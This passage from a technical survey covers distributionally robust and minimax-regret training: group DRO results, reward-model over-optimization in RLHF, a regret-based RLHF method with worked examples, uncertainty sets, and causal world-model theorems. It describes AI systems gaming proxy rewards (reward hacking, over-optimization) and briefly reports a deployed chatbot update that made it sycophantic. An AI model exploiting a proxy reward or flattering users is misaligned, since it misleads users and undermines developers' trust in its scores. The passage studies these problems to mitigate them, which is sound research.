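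But training against a small set of shifts helps only if the set includes the one that occurs. On satellite images taken in later years, group DRO scored lower than ERM both on average (51.9% against 53.3%) and in the worst region (30.4% against 32.4%). On tissue samples from new hospitals, group DRO also brought no gain, scoring 68.5% to ERM's 70.6%, though that difference is within the likely error. The best version of the constrained method roughly matched ERM's worst-region and hospital results.

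### Breaking ties and mixing objectives

The staged version of minimax regret is close to a *lexicographic* rule, which compares policies by their largest regret, then breaks ties by the next largest, and so on. Such a rule would separate the two agents in the T-maze example without increasing the largest regret. But it only breaks exact ties, so a policy with a largest regret of 1.00 that fails every ordinary maze still ranks above one with a largest regret of 1.01 that solves them all.

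A mixture allows that exchange. The developer gives weight 1 − ε to the average return and weight ε to the worst case. For returns, this is the same as guarding against every distribution in which a share ε of levels can be anything:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}[V(\pi;\theta)]+\varepsilon\min_{\theta\in U}V(\pi;\theta)\;=\;\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim(1-\varepsilon)\Lambda+\varepsilon Q}[V(\pi;\theta)]$$

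where Q is any distribution over U. In the three-policy table, this mixture never picks the all-rounder. The corner-runner and the all-rounder both have a worst return of 0, so the corner-runner wins until ε reaches about 0.86, and the cautious policy wins above that.

Subtracting ε times the largest regret instead works much better. The all-rounder then wins whenever ε is above about 0.011. Even if the common maze replaced the rare one throughout training, an ε just above 0.1 would be enough.

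Mixing objectives doesn't remove every loss in ordinary performance. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) replaces the strict worst case with a smoother criterion that gives extra weight to bad distributions. This criterion still gives outliers too much weight, so the method adds a filter similar to DORO's. Developers can also mix models instead of objectives. On CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 attack, the smallest gap Bunzel found to the best standard model was 4.3 points, for a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

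For agents, the simplest mixture is to train on random levels part of the time. Robust PLR avoids this because training on random levels weakens the regret guarantee, but how much it weakens depends on their share of training. By the bound given earlier, if returns lie between 0 and 1 and random levels make up 5% of training, the agent's largest regret at equilibrium is at most 0.1 above the lowest possible. An agent that otherwise trains only on T-mazes would still see ordinary mazes in that 5%, though it might take twenty times as long to learn them as it would with random levels alone.

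## Robust training when the reward is itself an estimate

In a maze, a few lines of code can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. No such check exists for whether an answer to a medical question is helpful, so developers of language models have to estimate the reward from human judgments. A developer who wants a robust policy must then train it to do well across a set of possible reward functions instead of a set of levels.

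The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a second network, the reward model, so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one people prefer. In the standard version, a response that scores 1 higher should win about 73% of comparisons. The developer then trains the language model to write responses with high scores, often with a penalty on its KL divergence from the starting model.

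### When the score rises and quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because having people rate every response would cost too much, and trained a language model on a weaker proxy of it. As training continued and the language model moved further from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this *over-optimization*.

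With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curve they fitted to the gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The curve peaks at some distance and is back to zero improvement at about 2.7 times that distance. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the responses. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

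The pattern also appears when the reward comes from grading rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions reached its highest gold score, 31.2%, around step 240. The gold score had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

A related problem occurred in a deployed system in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* gives an early assessment that several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check.

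Optimizing against an imperfect reward model doesn't always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks every response correctly, so picking the highest-scoring of n responses can't make true quality fall systematically as n grows. Developers can slow over-optimization by collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round brings a smaller gain.

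### Regret over reward functions

Minimizing regret under an uncertain reward is older than RLHF. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) traces it to 2004 work by Boutilier and co-authors on decision aids for people whose preferences are only partly known. The paper also warns that small regret over one set of options doesn't imply accurate knowledge of the preferences, and that the bound generally doesn't carry over to a different set.

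Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the idea to language models, building on the general framework of *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*. They start with a Wasserstein ball of distributions over reward functions, because users want different things. They then prove that only each response's average reward matters, which reduces the ball to a much simpler set.

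Take one prompt and imagine a numbered list of all possible responses. The policy gives response i a probability π_i, and the reward model gives it an estimated reward r̂_i. The uncertainty set U contains every list of rewards s whose errors add up to at most a budget δ, so that Σ|s_i − r̂_i| ≤ δ. The worst-case-value problem (DRO) and the worst-case-regret problem are

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{s\in U}\sum_i \pi_i s_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\pi}\max_{s\in U}\Big[\max_i s_i-\sum_i\pi_i s_i\Big]$$

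In both, the adversary's best move has a simple form. To lower the policy's value, it takes δ off the reward of the response that the policy uses most. To raise regret, it can add δ to the reward of a single response that the policy uses too little. If it picks response i, the best policy earns r̂_i + δ there, while the developer's policy gains only δπ_i. Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of spending the budget hurts more, so the worst-case value and the worst-case regret are

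$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta+\max_i\,(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i$$

### Three responses and a budget of 2

Suppose three responses have estimated rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. Greedy training treats the estimates as correct, so the trained policy always gives the first response.

| Policy | Probabilities | Average estimated reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
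|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | (1, 0, 0) | **3** | 1 | 1 |
| DRO | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.5 | **1.5** | 1.5 |
| Minimax regret | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 2.75 | 1.25 | **0.75** |

The greedy policy has a regret of 1 when the adversary raises the second response's reward from 2 to 4. The minimax-regret policy has a regret of 0.75 whether the adversary raises the first response's reward to 5 or the second's to 4. DRO's coin toss has the largest regret of the three because the adversary can raise the first response's reward to 5, and the policy chooses that response only half the time.

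Wang and colleagues call the general solution *water-filling*. Every response except the top one gets probability

$$\pi_i=\frac{\max(\hat r_i-t,\;0)}{\delta}$$

and the top response gets the rest. To find the threshold t, start at the top score and lower t until the amounts by which scores exceed it add up to δ. Here (3 − t) + (2 − t) = 2 gives t = 1.5, so the second response gets (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25.

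Sometimes the threshold t has to stop falling sooner. Lowering it by a small amount h reduces the adversary's best opportunity by h, but moves h/δ of probability from the top response to each other response above the threshold. This is worth doing only while the gaps between those responses' scores and the top score add up to less than δ. The second response scores 1 below the top, so a developer with a budget δ of 1 or less should not hedge at all.

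| Budget δ | DRO | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.625, 0.375, 0) |
| 20 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) |

As the budget grows, DRO jumps from one response to an even split between two, then among all three, and its penalty does not depend on which response scores highest. The regret solution changes gradually and keeps higher-scoring responses more likely. With an unlimited budget, both approach equal probability for every possible response, which for a language model would be random text.

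### From the formula to a bonus

A language model can write too many responses to list, so Wang and colleagues turn the solution into a change to the reward. They show that taking gradient steps to lower worst-case regret is the same as ordinary training with a bonus of δ for the response with the highest r̂_i − δπ_i.

If the policy is greedy in the example, this value is 3 − 2 = 1 for the first response and 2 for the second. The second response gets the bonus, the rewards become 3, 4 and 0, and training shifts probability toward the second response. Once that response's probability passes 0.25, the bonus moves to the first response and training shifts probability back.

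In practice they add the bonus to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A "hard" variant gives the whole bonus to one sampled response. A "soft" variant divides it among the group, giving more to responses with high scores and low probability, which makes training less sensitive to one noisy sample. They also let the budget grow with the model's KL divergence from its starting point, because the reward model is likely to be less accurate on responses unlike those it was trained on. The additions take little computing time compared with generating the responses.

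### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters, for 300 updates, sampling 16 responses per prompt of at most 128 tokens (word pieces) each. The proxy was a reward model with about 184 million parameters. A separate, larger reward model, the judge, scored responses to 512 held-out prompts. The proxy and the judge ranked the two responses in the same order on 85.7% of 5,000 test pairs. The table gives each method's highest judge score during training, measured as improvement over the starting model and averaged over five random seeds.

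| Method | Peak judge score | Proxy score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft bonus and growing budget | **1.43** | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO, an older standard method | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Five reward models, minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |

DRO did much worse than methods that ignored the uncertainty, which supports the complaint that worst-case value is too pessimistic. The evidence for regret is weaker. The hard variant, which follows the theory most directly, did worse than both GRPO and PPO. The gain came from the soft bonus and the growing budget, and Wang and colleagues chose the soft variant's settings with a grid search over 20 combinations. They describe no comparable search for DRO, so some of the gap between 1.43 and 0.79 may come from tuning.

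The judge labeled the 20,000 pairs used to fine-tune the proxy, helped set the initial budget, and provided the scores that guided the tuning, though it never supplied the reward during training. It also determined where each method peaked, so a developer without such a judge wouldn't know when to stop. The judge is itself a model and may share blind spots with the proxy, and no people rated the results.

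Two further runs used different proxies. All the methods performed similarly with a larger reward model that agreed with the judge on 95.2% of pairs. Over-optimization was worst with an untuned proxy that agreed on only 73.6%. Wang and colleagues report the clearest gain from the regret method with the proxy that agreed on 85.7%, which is useful but still often wrong.

### A theorem about correct rankings

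Wang and colleagues also prove that, with the same budget, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the DRO policy whenever the proxy ranks the responses correctly, even if its scores are far off. If the true rewards in the example are 4, 1 and 0, the regret policy earns 3.25 and the DRO policy earns 2.5.

But a developer with a correct ranking doesn't need to hedge, and the greedy policy earns 4. The theorem therefore covers a case where neither precaution is necessary. When the ranking is wrong, the order can reverse. With true rewards of 2, 3 and 0, also within the budget, DRO earns 2.5, the regret policy 2.25 and the greedy policy 2.

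The regret policy here is exactly halfway between the other two, so its average return over any mixture of these cases is also halfway between theirs and can't exceed both. Its lead over both GRPO and DRO in the experiment must therefore come from prompts with more complicated errors, or from how the bonus changes the course of training.

A second argument concerns what the guarantees depend on. DRO's bound gets worse when the best policy often gives responses that are rare in the reward model's training data. The regret bound depends on how that policy differs from the other policies that might be best, so rare responses that they give equally often cancel out. But because it must cover all of those policies, the regret bound can be looser than DRO's if one of them relies heavily on rare responses.

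### Other ways to distrust a reward

Most other robust methods guard against low value or high loss. Several train multiple reward models and use the disagreement among them. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that taking the lowest score for each response works as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) mix the lowest score from such a set with the score of one trusted model, because they found an inherent trade-off between the two.

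Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining the scores are versions of one formula. An adversary changes the distribution p of possible rewards for a response and pays β per unit of KL divergence, which leaves an effective reward of

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

A very large β gives the mean of the models' scores, and a β near zero gives the minimum. If p is a bell curve, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. If eight models score a response 2 and two score it 0, the mean is 1.6, and the general formula gives 1.18 with β = 1. With β = 0.1 it gives 0.16, but the bell-curve formula gives −1.6, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues also show that a Bayesian approach, which averages over the possible rewards instead of letting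 an adversary choose, reverses the sign, so uncertainty raises the effective reward.

These ensembles can identify responses with doubtful scores, unless the models all make the same mistake. The regret method can't, because its budget limits only the total error for each prompt.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, guard against every reward function that has a given correlation ρ with the proxy on the behavior of a reference policy. If the true reward is in that set, and both rewards are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the improvement over the reference policy is at least

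$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]^2}$$

where χ² measures how far the new policy's behavior has moved from the reference. For a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation, this guarantees an improvement only if χ² is below 1.19 when ρ = 0.4, but up to 5.26 when ρ = 0.9. All the rewards in the set give the reference policy the same return, so the worst-case value and the worst-case improvement over that policy rank policies identically.

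Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments, including an RLHF task with a 70-million-parameter model as the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. It had better worst-case returns than earlier methods and competitive true returns. They acknowledge that such a broad set of possible rewards can make a policy too cautious. They also tried a smaller set, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but that version lost its advantage when the test used features missing from training.

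Other work applies the uncertainty set to the preference data. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), whose method is unrelated to GRPO above, trains on the group of people whose preferences the model fits worst. To limit the harm to everyone else, it can mix that group's loss with the average loss. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses Wasserstein and KL balls, and reports better results than DPO when the training and evaluation rewards differ. For a simple class of policies, its estimation error with n preference pairs shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many pairs. *TPO* (2026) combines shifts in groups, prompts and preferences in one uncertainty set.

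*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) trains the policy against all reward models that fit the preference data nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and collects new preferences during training. It proves a bound on cumulative regret, but not on the final policy's largest regret over those reward models.

### What would decide between value and regret

A larger test should give separate groups of people the roles that one judge played in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. One group would label the pairs for the proxy, a second would provide ratings for tuning and for deciding when to stop, and a third would rate only the final models. The language model should be far larger than half a billion parameters and write full-length answers. DRO, the regret method, and GRPO with a KL penalty would each get the same number of tuning runs, and both robust methods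 could use a growing budget.

The researchers would also need to know where the proxy ranks responses incorrectly. The third group could rate 16 sampled responses to each test prompt, which would show whether the group and the proxy have the same favorite and, if not, how much worse the proxy's favorite is. The theorem predicts that the regret objective beats DRO on prompts where they share a favorite. DRO is most likely to do better on prompts where the proxy's favorite is bad. Even a few of these could matter more than the rest if the mistakes are serious enough, as with dangerous medical advice.

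If the regret method again beats both alternatives on average and does no worse than DRO on the worst tenth of prompts, that is good evidence for using it. If it falls between them, as in the three-response example, the choice depends on how often the response the proxy scores highest is badly wrong. If GRPO with a KL penalty and a sensible stopping rule matches both robust methods, neither is worth the extra tuning.

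## Who chooses the set of situations, and what lies outside it

Wang and colleagues used a second reward model to help decide how far to distrust the first. Every robust method has a setting like this, and its guarantee covers only the situations that the setting admits. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy's largest regret over the set U is ε, and a share q of deployment falls outside U. Nothing limits regret out there except that it can't exceed 1, so

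$$\text{average regret in deployment}\;\le\;(1-q)\,\varepsilon+q$$

With ε = 0.02 and q = 0.05, the bound is 0.069, of which 0.05 comes from situations outside the set. Training until ε is zero would lower the bound only to 0.05. To lower it further, the developer has to widen the set.

### A radius from the data

The training sample may misrepresent the distribution it came from, so statisticians commonly make the divergence ball just large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%. At that level, with three possible mazes and the chi-squared divergence, the radius is about 5.99/n, where n is the number of sampled mazes.

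With 1,000 sampled mazes, the radius is 0.006. If the sample has the usual 90/9/1 mix, the worst-case average over the ball is 0.884 for the all-rounder and 0.878 for the corner-runner. With 10,000 mazes, the radius falls to 0.0006 and the corner-runner scores higher, 0.894 to 0.889. The two score equally at about 2,600 mazes. More data removes the protection because the ball guards only against an unrepresentative sample, and large samples are rarely very unrepresentative.

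A radius chosen this way does not depend on how much deployment will differ from training. If the common and rare mazes swap frequencies, the new distribution has a divergence of about 8 from the old one, more than a thousand times the radius for 1,000 mazes. A developer could set the radius to 8 by hand, but the ball would then also contain a distribution in which the nearly hopeless maze makes up 29% of levels instead of 1%. As *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* points out, the radius limits how much probability can move, but not which examples it moves to.

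### Known, simple and drifting groups

Group DRO controls where the probability goes, because the developer names the groups. But she has to assume that deployment will change only the proportions of those groups. The method gives no guarantee for a group she didn't list, or for a combination of features that cuts across her groups.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* replaces the list with an assumption about what a group looks like. The developer fixes a prior over reweighting rules before she sees the data, and must also choose a limit γ. The adversary may use only mixtures of rules whose KL divergence from the prior is at most γ, which favors rules that take few bits to describe. The argument for expecting simple groups is that neural networks tend to rely on simple features that work for most of the data, so they fail on the minority where such a feature stops working. This is plausible for backgrounds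 and lighting, but less so for a rare form of a disease that doctors can recognize only from a combination of many measurements.

Group DRO also assumes that the distribution within each group matches the training data. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, drop this assumption, because a group may have few samples and may change over time, as a hospital's patients can. They put a Wasserstein ball around each group's distribution and guard against every mixture of the distributions in those balls. Training alters the examples as for an ordinary Wasserstein ball, then reweights the groups by their losses on the altered examples, as in group DRO.

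Konti and colleagues know of no tractable way to enforce an exact radius for neural networks, so the developer sets the penalty per unit of distance and the radius follows from it. They tested the method on financial data with a small network and report advantages over earlier robust methods.

| Set | What the developer supplies | What she assumes about deployment | A shift outside the set |
|---|---|---|---|
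| Ball with a radius from the sample | A confidence level | It matches the source of the training data | A real change in frequencies |
| Known groups | Group labels | Only the proportions of the groups change | A new group |
| Simple groups | A prior over rules and a limit γ | The groups that grow are easy to describe | A rare group that only a complicated rule picks out |
| A ball around each group | Group labels and a distance penalty | Proportions change and each group drifts a little | A group that changes a lot |

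### Generating tasks and levels together

For an agent, the uncertainty set is whatever the level generator can produce, including any edits to its levels. Two recent projects tried to widen the set.

Most work on environment design varies the level and keeps the task fixed. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) varies both. Its levels are grid worlds with up to six rooms, containing doors, keys, balls and colored squares. A task is a small flowchart of events, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the end.

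Widening the set by varying both tasks and levels adds many unsolvable problems. For example, a task may require the agent to open a red door in a level without doors. When the researchers drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, and agents trained with domain randomization solved almost none of the sampled test problems. Robust PLR and ACCEL, which keep pairs with high estimated regret, did far better, and the share of solvable pairs in their buffers rose to nearly 100%.

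The researchers then let the task sampler use only objects present in the level, which made 83.4% of level-task pairs solvable. With this change, domain randomization scored about 92% on hand-designed test problems, matching the regret-based methods, which gained only 1 to 3 points. Most of the regret-based methods' advantage had come from screening out impossible pairs, and this rule did that equally well. Searching for regret is therefore most valuable when the developer can't write such a rule.

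ACCEL's edits could change the level, the task or both. Disabling either kind of edit reduced performance significantly. Performance also fell by about 40% when ACCEL made one edit at a time instead of seven to ten, perhaps because a useful new problem often needs both a new object and a new instruction that refers to it.

### Levels written as programs

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, use a language model as the generator. It writes Python programs for Craftax, the survival game from an earlier section. A program can choose the starting terrain and equipment, change rules such as how much damage an enemy does, and set a goal. Each program is really a small generator, because it produces a new layout for every attempt. The method, DiCode, repeats four steps:

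1. Choose an existing program that the agent solves at least half of the time, but whose later variants it solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these, favor programs with high learnability.
2. Give the language model a description of that program and the agent's success rates, and have it describe a new level.
3. Have it turn the description into code.
4. Run the code briefly and discard it if it crashes.

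The agent spends a fifth of its training in ordinary Craftax and the rest in new and replayed programs. Reaching a program's goal earns a large bonus. Without the bonus, agents collected easy rewards such as food instead of pursuing the goal, which made levels look too hard.

Mitsides and colleagues tested the agents on 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds. DiCode's agents had an average return of 48.55. Ordinary training without a curriculum came next at 41.59, and PLR, SFL and domain randomization did no better than that. Those methods could choose only the random seed that lays out the terrain, which limited how much they could vary the training worlds. DiCode's agents defeated a gnome warrior, a late-game enemy, in 15% of attempts, and the other methods' agents never did.

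In one ablation, the language model could set goals but not change the world or its rules, and the return was 42.82. In another, it could change everything but had no information about the agent's performance, and the return was 41.12. The wider set of situations helped only when the agent's results guided the search.

The game engine still limits what the language model can write. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that the model can configure the world but can't invent new physical laws, and that each new domain needs its own interface.

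### Tests outside the generator's range

Neither project shows how well its agents handle situations that the generator could not have produced. DiCode's test worlds came from ordinary Craftax, where the agents had also trained, so the result shows that agents learn that game better from a wider training set. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues wrote 150 test problems by hand, some within the training range and some outside it, but their headline score combines both kinds.

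One of their results suggests that widening the set of situations can lower performance on a fixed test. When they replaced simple sequences of events with tasks that could branch, the agents had more kinds of task to learn, and robust PLR's solve rate on the same hand-designed problems fell by about 35%.

Parker-Holder and colleagues still provide the clearest test outside the training range, using mazes far larger than any in training. Only the size and layout were new, while walls, moves and goals worked as before. A harder test would change a rule that the generator holds fixed, for example by having doors lock behind the agent, and report results inside and outside the training range separately.

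### Robust agents and causal models

There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble outside the set. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under a rich enough family of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it can predict the effects of interventions, which correlations alone cannot.

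The theorem assumes the following:

- The agent makes a decision that doesn't affect the variables that determine its reward, as when a model labels a photograph. Most control tasks, including mazes, violate this, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves, so no single policy is best everywhere.
- The agent has low regret under every *local intervention* and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing it or shifting it by a set amount.

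The agent may be told which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs at least the same knowledge.

The proof recovers the causal model by finding where the agent's decision changes. Suppose a driver can't see whether the road is icy. Driving normally earns 1 on a dry road and −3 on an icy one, and driving slowly always earns 0. Let p be the chance of ice when an experimenter forces the night to be cold. Driving normally then earns (1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p on average.

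The experimenter tells the driver that, with probability q, she will only make the night cold, and that otherwise she will also dry the road. Driving normally now earns

$$q\,(1-4p)+(1-q)\cdot 1\;=\;1-4pq$$

An optimal driver drives normally when 4pq is below 1 and slowly when it is above 1. If he switches at q = 0.5, p must be 0.5. The experimenter repeats the procedure with warm nights, mixing in a road that she has iced. If she finds a 5% chance of ice, then temperature influences ice, because setting the temperature changed the chance of ice. She could not have learned this from records of ordinary nights, because a third factor might have caused both the cold and the ice.

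A driver with a small regret may switch slightly early or late. If his regret is at most 0.1, a switch at q = 0.5 shows only that p is between 0.45 and 0.55. In general, for small regrets, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may omit weak causal links. The theorem also excludes a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the rewards but never their average.

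Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any reward that depends on the modeled variables, even under a broader class of interventions than the agent was tested on. But some shifts are not interventions. For example, adding a cat to the maze introduces a variable that the model doesn't contain.

### World models in general agents

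A later result covers agents whose actions change their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals in one fixed environment with finitely many states, all of them visible and reachable. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy. They prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can then estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

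$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof again looks for the point where the agent switches its choice. Suppose the agent gets 50 tries at the door that opens one time in ten, and can succeed in either of two ways: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of them. A perfect agent picks "more than k" up to k = 4 and "at most k" from k = 5, so the estimate of the door's chance of opening is about 5/50 = 0.1. Each of these goals has 101 subgoals. For an agent with δ = 0.5, whose chance of success may be as low as half the best achievable, the error in the estimate is at most 0.06. With 10,001 subgoals per goal, it is at most 0.006.

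An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is an exception. It only needs to know which action is best, so it can be optimal without its choices showing anything about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem proves that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes the requirement that the agent see everything, and shows that goals built from only two different subgoals are enough.

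In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The researchers still recovered an accurate model of the environment, because the agents' average regret was low. An agent may therefore learn how its environment works even if its worst-case regret is large.

Knowing the transition probabilities is not enough for robustness to new environments. Suppose a warning light and an alarm always change in the same step. An agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which one triggers the other. But if someone cuts the wire to the light, the agent needs to know this to predict whether the alarm will still sound. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

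### Paying for causal information, or eliciting it

A skeptic can take these theorems as a limit on what any training objective can do. If robustness requires causal knowledge, changing the objective doesn't supply it. Richens and Everitt give an example from supervised learning. Labels may cause features, or features may cause labels, and the same training data can fit both. A model that had low regret under shifts in either would have to encode which is true, so no algorithm can guarantee low regret from the data without further assumptions. On this reading, the developer makes robustness possible by building a simulator that can move the cheese, and minimax regret only makes good use of that simulator. The work of Zhai and colleagues on large networks fits this view, since reweighting the same examples barely changed the final model.

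Training on a limited set of shifts may still prepare an agent for others. To keep its regret low across enough different shifts, an agent needs something equivalent to a causal model, and by the converse theorem that model also covers tasks and shifts the agent never trained on. Richens and Everitt cite a language model trained only to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and editing that representation changed the predicted moves to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. But the language model learned by ordinary prediction, so it is better evidence that such internal models can emerge than that a robust objective is needed to produce them.

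Richens and Everitt accept part of the skeptic's case. An incentive to learn a causal model doesn't help if the training data can't identify the model. The theorem also doesn't show that a network trained on some shifts will handle the rest. A lookup table with a good policy for every shift in the family would satisfy the theorem's conditions but be useless for any shift outside the family.

An experiment could distinguish the two readings. Researchers would build a simulator with ten factors that affect the reward, such as friction, lighting and the position of the goal. They would vary some factors in training and intervene on the others only in testing. In one version, the training data would contain enough information to work out the untouched factors' effects. In the other, each untouched factor would always move together with a second factor, so the data could not separate their effects.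 Agents would train with domain randomization or minimax regret, using the same simulator and computing time.

Under both readings, the agent should fail in the version without the information unless it has knowledge from elsewhere. A pretrained language model might, because people have written a great deal about friction. In the other version, if the hopeful reading is right, regret on the untouched factors should fall as the number of varied factors grows, and fall further under minimax regret. Asking the agent questions like the ones about the icy road should then recover causal links it never saw tested. If the two objectives do equally well there, or if regret on a factor falls only once training varies that factor directly, the skeptic is right that the information matters and the objective doesn't.
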